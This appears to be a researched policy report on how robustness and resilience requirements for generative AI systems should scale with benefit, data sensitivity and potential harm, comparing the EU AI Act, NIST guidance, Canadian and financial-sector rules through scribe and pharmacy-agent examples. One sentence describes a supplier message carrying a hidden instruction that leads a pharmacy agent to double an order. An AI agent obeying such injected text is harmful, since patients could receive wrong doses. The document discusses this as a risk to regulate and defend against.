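# How robust and resilient generative AI systems should be: scaling requirements to benefit, data sensitivity and potential harm

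## What it means to scale robustness and resilience requirements

A generative AI system consists of a model that produces text, code, images or actions, together with the software, data, tools and people around it. Organisations use these systems for work ranging from drafting advertisements to renewing prescriptions. All such systems sometimes malfunction, meaning they depart from intended behaviour, such as by giving a wrong answer, taking an unauthorised action, leaking private data or ceasing to respond. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs, surroundings or components are abnormal. Resilience is the ability to limit a failure, keep essential functions running and recover.

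Scaling a requirement means setting it higher or lower according to the benefit a system brings, the sensitivity of the data it handles and the harm it could do. Few people would expect as much robustness and resilience from a system that drafts advertisements as from one that alters prescriptions. There is no agreement on who should set the level, by what rule, or how much of the requirement should be met by the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and how much by the deployer, which uses it.

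### Robustness without resilience, and the reverse

The standard definitions of robustness and resilience overlap. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, robustness means maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances and limiting harm to people in unexpected settings. Resilience means withstanding an adverse event and returning to normal afterward. According to SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, some practitioners limit resilience to what a system does after an adverse event, while others include preparations. A draft vocabulary from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2024), also includes preparations and notes that what people need from a system during a disruption can differ from what they need on an ordinary day. For example, a pharmacy has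 to fill urgent prescriptions during an outage but can delay the others.

The broad reading of resilience includes robustness, since resisting a disruption then counts as resilience. The narrower reading works better for setting requirements, because robustness comes from better models and more testing, while resilience comes from backups, logs and practised staff.

Suppose a clinic loses its internet connection for an hour one morning. The clinic uses an AI scribe, software that records consultations and drafts the notes. If the scribe stores the audio on the doctor's laptop and finishes the notes when the connection returns, it is robust to the outage. But if the clinic has thrown out its paper templates and its staff are out of practice, a failure of the scribe itself would force the clinic to close. At a second clinic, the scribe is fragile but the system as a whole is resilient. The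 scribe freezes as soon as the connection drops, so the doctors type their notes from a template they practise with every month. Patients wait a few extra minutes, and everything is back to normal by noon.

The same split appears in finance. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a firm's model can be accurate, fair and well documented even though the firm depends on a single outside provider and has not rehearsed how to keep operating if that provider fails.

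### Robustness of what, and to what

Calling a system "robust" conveys very little by itself. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the common intuition that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. They note that this intuition doesn't specify which changes and outputs matter, or how small the changes should be. They propose asking two questions of any claim that a system is robust.

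To answer "Robustness of what?", testers choose the measure of performance that has to hold steady. For a filter that selects videos safe for children, precision matters most. This is the share of the videos it lets through that really are harmless, and losing some acceptable videos is tolerable. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall, the share of actual thefts that the system flags, and accept false alarms. Testers measure the chosen figure under ordinary conditions, then decide how far it may fall under stress. Tamponi and colleagues would allow a smaller fall where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions.

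The question "Robustness to what?" identifies the disturbances a system is meant to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two image classifiers that detect disease, both neural networks of the same general type. Researchers tested one, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, on images they had deliberately altered to mislead it. Another team trained the other, a tuberculosis classifier, on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. A hospital could infer almost nothing about performance on one test from a pass on the other.

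Tests of agents, generative AI systems that take actions through tools, support this. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks with one source of information altered: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false, but left the task solvable. Every model did worse, with an average relative loss of 21.8% on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on tasks across ordinary software applications.

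Results vary widely around the averages. On the professional tasks, the disturbances lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 84.0 to 80.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 88.0 to 47.0. Kimi-K3 lost the least of the ten models on that set (2.5%) but came sixth on the software tasks (28.1%). Each set has only 25 tasks, so small differences in rank mean little, but a drop of 41 points is hard to attribute to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs robustness in a particular setting should measure it there. Disturbances can also be categorised in other ways, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for instance, separates tool faults, changes in the environment and rewordings of the request.

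### Why generative AI strains older methods

Engineers have used the same methods to measure the reliability of machines for decades, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, think most of these methods still apply to AI once their terms are redefined. A "repair" may be a round of retraining, and tool calls may replace miles driven as the measure of use. Some of the methods' assumptions fit AI systems badly, though.

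One robustness requirement is that the same input gives the same output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and about 9% with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Both models are old, and much of the variation was harmless rewording. But accuracy can also vary. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites Atil and colleagues, who found swings of up to 15% in accuracy between runs that should have been identical. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence of reliability. An agent that gets a task right 95% of the time will probably pass one trial, but it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty independent trials.

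Failures also often produce no error message. A language model whose performance has slipped keeps returning answers on time and in the expected format, and, as Shelby observes, a monitor that checks only whether the service is up will report no problem. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description so that it was false cut their agents' success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, apparently because the tool still ran and nothing signalled a mistake.

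The number of uses also matters, because one model may be used in thousands of products and its provider cannot test for conditions it does not know about. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems, and that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. A fault in a shared model can also reach every deployer on the same day.

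Finally, the provider can change a model that the deployer is already using. In the best-known case, which *PromptResponse* recounts, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists such version drift among fifteen failure modes of deployed systems. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Deployers may be unable to tell when that happens. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes but could not obtain a version identifier for any of them, so they could only record the dates on which they collected the notes.

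### Risk, and what an average hides

The usual way to combine how often a system fails with how bad its failures are is to multiply them:

risk = probability of failure × severity of the harm if it fails

NIST and the EU AI Act both describe risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Severity here is separate from likelihood, since a failure can be severe and almost never happen. Where failures vary in severity, Pan and colleagues use the average severity of those that occur.

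Two hypothetical systems show the problem with this. The first fails once in every 100 uses, and each failure costs £10. The second fails once in every million uses, and each failure costs £100,000. Both carry a risk of 10 pence per use. At 100,000 uses a year, the first system's deployer sees about a thousand small failures and learns to deal with them. The second system's deployer has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no failures that year, and may well conclude that it bought the better product.

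Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the multiplication for this reason. They preferred to call risk "probability and consequence", and defined it as a list of triplets: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how much damage it does. Sorting the list by damage gives a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least any given amount of damage. In the invented example, the curves show a difference between the two systems that the average does not. The chance per use of losing at least £10 is one in a hundred for the first system and one in a million for the second. The chance of losing at least £100,000 is zero for the first and one in a million for the second.

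Multiplying a failure's probability by its severity is good enough for ranking everyday errors, but a requirement meant to prevent disasters has to account for the most severe failures, for which there is the least data. This matters for agents in particular, because Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic.

### The three scaling factors

NIST argues that nobody can eliminate every failure, and that an organisation that tries will put scarce resources in the wrong places. Robustness and resilience requirements therefore have to vary between systems instead of being set at the highest standard everywhere.

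Potential harm enters the formula directly as severity. Data sensitivity overlaps with harm but is distinct from it, since a system can give a correct answer and still expose someone's medical history. NIST suggests a higher initial priority for systems trained on sensitive or protected data. Benefit is harder to apply because it can support opposite conclusions. A very useful system may deserve more tolerance for its failures, or it may need stronger protection because many people rely on it.

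### Three deployments of one model

Imagine that a single model, from a single provider, is at work in three places.

| Deployment | Benefit | Data | Worst plausible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy: drafts advertisements for an employee to edit | Hours of writing saved | Public product details, some unreleased plans | A false claim reaches customers, and the company pays refunds and a fine |
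| Clinical notes: drafts the record of a consultation for a clinician to sign | Less time on paperwork | Recordings of patients, health details | A false entry about an allergy or medicine leads to the wrong treatment |
| Pharmacy agent: changes orders in a pharmacy's database | Quicker refills, fewer gaps in treatment | Names, medicines and, by implication, diagnoses | Wrong doses enter many patients' orders before anyone notices, and some patients die |

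The marketing case needs little evidence. There is a good deal of evidence for clinical notes, and the benefit looks real but modest. Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US hospitals (summarised in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, and saw half an extra patient a week.

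Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through their three scribes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that still stood after checks by two AI models meant to refute it. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the error rate to 24.8%. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes failed, and even 28% is a lot for a busy clinician to catch.

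The pharmacy agent is hypothetical, but Utah has let a similar AI service, Doctronic, renew prescriptions since January 2026. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192. The state hopes to lighten clinicians' workload and widen access, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Under the design described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board wanted the programme stopped because renewed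 medicines can have side effects and interactions.

Early figures from Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah are encouraging but limited. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians work for Doctronic, and a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the patient was in danger. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests up to September. Doctronic also only renews what a doctor has already prescribed. An agent that can change a prescription has more ways to do harm, so Utah's results would make it look safer than it is.

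### Five views, and where they part

There are five main views on who or what should fix the level of robustness and resilience for systems like these.

- The law should sort systems into tiers by what people use them for, and every system in a tier should carry the same requirements.
- The organisation that uses a system should choose the standard, because it knows its own work and how much risk it can bear.
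- Every system should meet a numerical limit on failure, with evidence to show that it does.
- Minimum safeguards should follow from what a model is able to do, whatever the deployer intends to do with it.
- Those responsible for harm should pay for it and repair it afterwards, and detailed rules in advance should be few.

All five would probably place few requirements on the marketing copy. They disagree about the other two deployments because they answer a few questions differently. Should a pharmacy agent be allowed more errors because of the good it does, or fewer? Should clinical notes face stricter rules because of what they contain, even where a mistake would do little damage? Can anyone tell before release how bad the worst failure will be? If the model goes down, would a second model or provider keep working, or fail for the same reason? When a wrong dose gets into the database,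 how soon will somebody notice, and can they still undo it?

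## Tiers fixed in law by what the system is used for

One argument for writing requirements into law is that the people a system could harm may be unable to choose or test it, as with patients whose clinic uses an AI scribe to draft their notes. If every clinic set its own standard, a patient's protection would depend on which clinic was nearest. A legal tier gives the same minimum protection to everyone affected by the same kind of use. It also lets providers find out what they will have to prove before they spend money on a product, and those that test properly need not fear losing customers to cheaper rivals that don't.

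The strongest argument for fixing tiers in law is that a company that sets its own level has a reason to set it low. The provider and the deployer pay for testing and backups, while much of the harm from going without them falls on other people. One counterargument is that companies already want their products to work. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, report that the European Commission conceded this in its impact assessment for the Act, but still wanted legal requirements so that substandard companies would have to improve.

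The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and requires little of other systems beyond transparency. Its robustness requirements apply only to high-risk systems, although providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

### Who has to comply

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product regulated under existing product-safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement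 and critical infrastructure. The Act exempts some listed systems if they do not materially influence a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives document classification as an example of an exempt use.

Both routes depend on the "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider also classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities, so the party that profits has more say over the classification than the argument for legal tiers implies. The draft guidelines would limit this by requiring a provider that markets a system for almost any purpose either to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently or to treat the system as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted a high-risk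 use.

A deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A pharmacy chain that built an agent on a general-purpose model could therefore be legally responsible for the agent's robustness. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What Article 15 requires

The first paragraph of *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The second requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these qualities. Under the third, providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness they have tested.

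Most of the rules on malfunction are in the fourth paragraph, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. For a pharmacy agent, that would include a pharmacist mistyping a drug's name or a database returning last month's record. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures. They "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, meaning spare components that can take over, and "backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is compulsory only if the system could not be resilient enough without one.

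*Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals give the reasons for a law and are not binding by themselves. A pharmacy agent, for example, might stop and call a pharmacist whenever an order exceeds the maximum dose for the patient's age. This would catch a tenfold overdose, but not a dose within the normal range that is wrong for that patient, which is the kind of error a language model is prone to make.

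The rule on feedback loops requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. But a loop can form without further learning. If an AI scribe wrongly records an aspirin allergy and then reads the old notes before the next visit, it will probably repeat the error, and a clinician who sees the allergy in two notes has more reason to believe it. Nolte and colleagues think the first paragraph may still cover such loops, because they reduce accuracy over time.

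The fifth paragraph requires systems to be "resilient" against attacks, without the words "as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, and suggest that this is because providers have more control over their own faults than over outsiders. The distinction is awkward for agents because an attack and a fault can give a patient the same wrong dose. An agent might double an order because a supplier's message contains a hidden instruction, which is an attack, or because it misreads a legitimate message, which is a fault.

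Article 15 contains very little about recovery. It sets no maximum time for restoring a service and does not require that a deployer be able to undo what a system has done. The provider of a pharmacy agent could work only on making errors rarer and leave the pharmacy with no quick way to reverse a night's worth of wrong orders.

### Whether "appropriate" conflicts with "as resilient as possible"

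An "appropriate" level can vary with the circumstances, whereas "as resilient as possible", read literally, would hold a tool that ranks job applicants to the same standard as software that controls an infusion pump. It would also be hard to know when to stop adding safeguards. Two pharmacists could check every change that an agent proposes, for example, but then the agent would be of little use.

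Nolte and colleagues see no real contradiction between "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". They treat the first as the general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness. Taken alone, this would remove scaling from the robustness duty, but they read both phrases together with Article 8, which ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9, which accepts that some risk will remain.

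*Article 9*, also on the Commission's website, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. Monitoring after release may reveal others. The provider must reduce risks through design where it can, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance.

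Article 9 has the same tension. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", but the risk that remains only has to be "acceptable". The most workable reading is that the remaining risk must always be acceptable, and that providers must reduce it further where feasible. If a pharmacy agent's remaining risk is unacceptable, its provider may not sell it, even if the engineers cannot reduce the risk any further. If the risk is acceptable but a simple check on units would prevent some overdoses, the provider still has to add the check. It would not have to add a safeguard that defeated the agent's purpose or made it much less accurate.

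On this reading the two phrases are compatible, but almost all the scaling depends on the word "acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who decides what is acceptable. The provider decides first, and also chooses the test thresholds. An outside assessor or a national authority may disagree later, but neither has a set number to apply. The Act therefore specifies who must meet a standard much more precisely than how high the standard is, which weakens the argument that legal tiers take the choice away from those who profit.

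### The missing metrics and thresholds

Tamponi and colleagues complain that the robustness provisions state general objectives but give no parameters, metrics or thresholds. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or specify what it means to perform "consistently", even though some variation in performance is unavoidable.

The choice of metric can greatly affect how robust a system looks. Suppose background noise lowers an AI scribe's accuracy from 99% to 98% across all sentences, but from 97% to 80% on sentences about allergies. A provider that is free to choose the metric can report a loss of one percentage point. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever measure of fairness makes their model look best.

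Another difficulty is that most research tests models, while the Act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues propose that providers assess each component separately and derive the overall result from those assessments. For a pharmacy agent, the components would include the model, the connection to the database and the screen on which a pharmacist approves changes. The system could fail even if each component passed its own test, for instance if the model wrote doses in milligrams and the database expected micrograms. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components depend on one another and suggest a formal description of how to evaluate the entire system, but nobody yet requires one.

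Defenders of the Act can reply that legislators never intended it to contain the numbers. EU product law usually states essential requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to use these standards, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard carries a presumption of conformity once the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. This division of labour is sensible because parliaments cannot amend a statute every time tests for language models improve.

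The robustness standard does not exist yet. The Commission first asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. That year, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness as a single project, and *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, called the planned standard an important reference. But by July 2026, the major drafts listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, did not include one on robustness. DIN has since opened a separate project for robustness, with a start date of 4 August 2026, fifteen months after the original deadline.

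Standards for related duties are further along. CEN and CENELEC have published one on quality management. In May 2026 they sent out two drafts for comment: *AI Risk Management* (2026), which relates to Article 9, and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the formal vote if they do well at the comment stage, and to deal with the comments in the next version. A provider could then gain the presumption of conformity from a text with known defects.

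Even a finished standard might be too general to help. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission's research centre wants a few standards that apply across all sectors and are clear enough for specific uses, which they consider hardly feasible. They also found that existing and planned work on robustness focused on neural networks as a single category and largely left out generative systems. Large language models are neural networks, so some of the methods should apply to them. But a method for checking whether a classifier still recognises a tumour in a blurred image does not show how to score a consultation note that is fluent and mostly right but omits one medicine.

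They propose building standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles. Standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter for the use, the data and the type of model. A pharmacy standard might require tests with misspelled drug names, mixed-up units, outdated records and a database that stops responding halfway through a change. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, and providers could propose additions between official updates.

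This would answer much of the criticism about vagueness, and it suits a technology that changes faster than standards do. It would also mean writing many more standards, when CEN and CENELEC have not finished the general one. Somebody would still have to decide how many wrong doses are acceptable. If a standards committee decides, its membership matters, since AI providers traditionally take part in such work. The European Ombudsman has questioned how transparent the process is, after the Commission replied that it could not share the committee's minutes with the public.

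### The delay to the high-risk duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, mainly because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the duties themselves did not change.

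As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any system. The delay is defensible because companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without an agreed way of doing so. But the final text appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the first of the old deadlines, which weakens the claim that legal tiers are predictable.

If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its provider can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For generative AI, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. A provider might call an update minor even if it lowered accuracy as sharply as an update to GPT-4 did on questions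 about prime numbers in 2023.

### Which of the three deployments would be high-risk

The marketing system would almost certainly not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list advertising copy and the system is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one. Even for regulated products, reputational harm and purely financial loss do not count as endangering health and safety under the draft guidelines.

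Clinical note-taking is harder to classify because its tier depends on whether the scribe is a medical device. Under EU device law, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. Software that only stores or transmits records is usually not a device. A scribe that writes down what people said looks closer to record-keeping. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines treat the triage of emergency patients as high-risk but exclude tools that transcribe emergency calls.

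However, a scribe also filters what it transcribes, and a provider may later add a feature that suggests a diagnosis or warns of a drug interaction. That feature would probably make the scribe a medical device and put it in the high-risk tier. If the scribe has no such feature and its provider advertises it purely as a documentation tool, the provider has a good case for staying outside the tier. The scribe would then still have to protect patients' data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but it would not have to meet Article 15. Yet documentation alone can put a false allergy into a patient's record, as it did in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

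The pharmacy agent is the most likely of the three to be high-risk, but this isn't certain either. If it chooses or adjusts a patient's dose, it is probably a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it only enters changes that a doctor has already approved, its provider could describe it as administrative software. Annex III would cover it if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but not if a private pharmacy used it to process refills.

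The Act contains a test based on the consequences of failure, but it applies only to components of products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's draft guidelines illustrate the test with household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though its purpose is only to save energy. One that schedules the heating is not, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. An ordinary pharmacy database is usually not a product regulated by EU safety law, so the test usually does not cover the agent, even though the agent could kill people.

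The July 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems that only assist users, automate work or make a service more efficient no longer count as performing a safety function, although according to Cooley's summary they can still qualify if their failure would be dangerous. The draft guidelines use the older definition, so they will have to change before they are final.

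An agent that could poison dozens of patients might therefore fall outside the high-risk tier, and be exempt from Article 15, because of a few words in its provider's product description.

### Canada's graduated levels

Canada's federal government sorts its own systems into four levels rather than drawing such a sharp boundary. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued in 2019 and amended since, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines its system's level. At level I the effects of a decision are brief and reversible, while at level IV they are permanent and irreversible.

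The duties increase with the level. In the original directive, a system at level I or II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision, and departments needed contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system became unavailable. A level IV system also needed the Treasury Board's approval before it could operate.

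The directive's contingency requirement is more definite than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act, which leaves the choice of backup to the provider. But it is aimed at outages, so a system that stays online while giving false answers would not trigger the contingency plan. The directive also has a much narrower scope than the AI Act, because it applies to federal departments and would not cover a private clinic or pharmacy.

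If a regulator applied the four levels to the three deployments, the marketing system would probably be at level I and the pharmacy agent at level IV. The clinical notes system would be difficult to score. A clinician who notices a false allergy can delete it in seconds, which suggests level I or II. If nobody notices, the patient may go without aspirin during a heart attack, and that harm can be permanent. The department that wanted to use the system would fill in the questionnaire itself, so it would have to decide which of these outcomes to score.

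## Standards chosen by the organisation that uses the system

Two pharmacies could use the same agent and need very different safeguards. Suppose one is inside a hospital, has four pharmacists on duty and prints a list of urgent orders every hour. The other is a high-street shop where one pharmacist works alone in the evenings and nobody has processed an order by hand for a year. If the agent stopped for an hour, the hospital pharmacy would be busier than usual, while the shop might have to turn patients away. A law that put both agents in the same tier would require too much of the hospital or too little of the shop.

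The main reason for letting the deployer set the standard is that it knows what it uses the system for, who checks the output, how busy those people are and what would take over in a failure. The provider usually knows more about the model but less about these things. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations take on the risk-management tasks for which they have enough information and ability to act, or much more of these than others in the supply chain. If a pharmacy used the system, the provider would test how well the model handles misspelled drug names, and the pharmacy would decide how long its patients can wait when the system fails.

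A deployer can also revise its judgment quickly. Changing the dates in the EU AI Act took an amending regulation, but a pharmacy can tighten its checks the same day its provider updates the model. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. That counts against setting any standard once and never revising it, although a law could also require continuous monitoring.

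### The NIST framework and its profile for generative AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) is a voluntary guide for organisations that want to set their own standards. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, adds a long list of suggested actions for generative systems, and each organisation picks those that apply to it.

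Suppose a clinic follows this guidance before it buys an AI scribe. It first maps the context, recording what the notes are for, who will read them, what the scribe depends on and how people might misuse it. NIST suggests consulting experts in the field and looking at incident reports from similar systems. The clinic might learn that a nearby hospital reads its notes in emergencies, which makes a wrongly recorded allergy more dangerous than the clinic assumed.

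The clinic also sets its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. The clinic should follow any limits set by law or its profession, and choose a reasonable tolerance itself where there are none.

Govern 1.3 of the profile covers how to turn a risk tolerance into requirements. NIST lists factors for sorting systems into tiers, including harm to rights or public safety, dependence on other IT systems, and how much performance varies over time. The list includes neither the benefit of a system nor the sensitivity of its data, although the profile mentions both elsewhere. An organisation that relied on this list alone would scale its requirements almost entirely by potential harm.

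Govern 1.3 also recommends minimum thresholds that a system must meet before anyone approves it for use. The clinic might reject any scribe that puts a wrong allergy or medicine in more than 1% of notes. The scribes that Fox and colleagues audited would probably fail, because many of their errors involved allergies and medicines.

The clinic should measure the scribe to show that the remaining risk is within the clinic's tolerance and that the scribe can "fail safely", particularly when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness and response time to failures. NIST warns against generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests. For example, it notes that passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. The clinic would learn more by trying the scribe in a noisy room, with an interpreter present,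 or on a connection that keeps dropping.

The profile covers recovery in much more detail than Article 15 of the EU AI Act. NIST suggests that organisations regularly rehearse their response to a supplier's failure, test their fallback (which may be manual work), and keep a record of near misses. It also suggests reviewing each incident afterwards and checking whether the recovery plan worked.

They should also decide in advance what would justify switching a system off, and how to tell users about the alternatives. For example, the clinic might withdraw its scribe and return to typed templates if it records two false allergies in a month. If severe harm is already occurring, NIST advises stopping deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

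The framework sets no numerical limit on errors. A clinic that tolerated a serious error in one note out of ten could document its reasons and follow the procedure as faithfully as a clinic that tolerated one in a thousand. It is also unclear how much the procedure helps. NIST published the framework in 2023 and left evaluating its effectiveness for later.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is still current, but the online edition carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those removals should have little effect on the advice about robustness and recovery.

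*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned profile for critical infrastructure, where operators may need systems that behave predictably, lose functions gradually and stop safely. The profile would also help operators tell their suppliers what they require. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using registers to bring the risks of individual systems to senior leaders' attention.

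NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 and limited it to risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out those of more advanced future systems. An organisation deploying an agent in late 2026 therefore has to add a good deal of its own guidance.

### Tolerances for disruption in finance

Financial regulators also let firms choose their own level of resilience, but they require firms to choose one and they check the choice. Under UK operational resilience rules that took full effect in March 2025, banks, insurers and many other firms must identify their "important business services", whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an "impact tolerance", which is the most disruption it could allow and must include a length of time.

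A bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for two hours. It then has to identify the people, technology and suppliers that the service depends on, and test whether it could keep an outage within two hours in severe but plausible scenarios. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the framework has focused mainly on each firm's ability to prevent, respond to and recover from disruption.

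The bank chooses the figure of two hours, but the regulators specify whose harm it must consider. NIST's definition of risk tolerance refers instead to the organisation's own objectives. A bank might lose very little money in a weekend outage that left thousands of people unable to buy food, but the UK rules require it to set its tolerance by what happens to those people.

The tolerance also applies to the service, not to any particular piece of software. If an AI model fails and staff take over its work within the hour, the bank stays within its limit. The bank can therefore spend on a more robust model or a better fallback, whichever protects customers more cheaply.

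The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a similar structure but covers technology in more detail. Financial firms must identify their critical or important functions and set limits on how long a function may be down (the recovery time) and how much recent data the firm may lose (the recovery point). Where a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm also needs a plan for leaving that supplier without interrupting its service.

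These rules work better for outages and cyberattacks than for failures that produce no error message. If a bank's chatbot gives customers the wrong repayment date, the bank may not know there is a disruption to measure.

### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

A firm can set a sensible tolerance for itself without knowing how many of its competitors rely on the same supplier. Supervisors have become more worried about this as firms buy more of their technology from outside. Firms attributed 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA in 2025 to a third party. The figure in the title of Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. "High-materiality" systems are those that matter most to the firm, so firms no longer confine outside AI to minor tasks.

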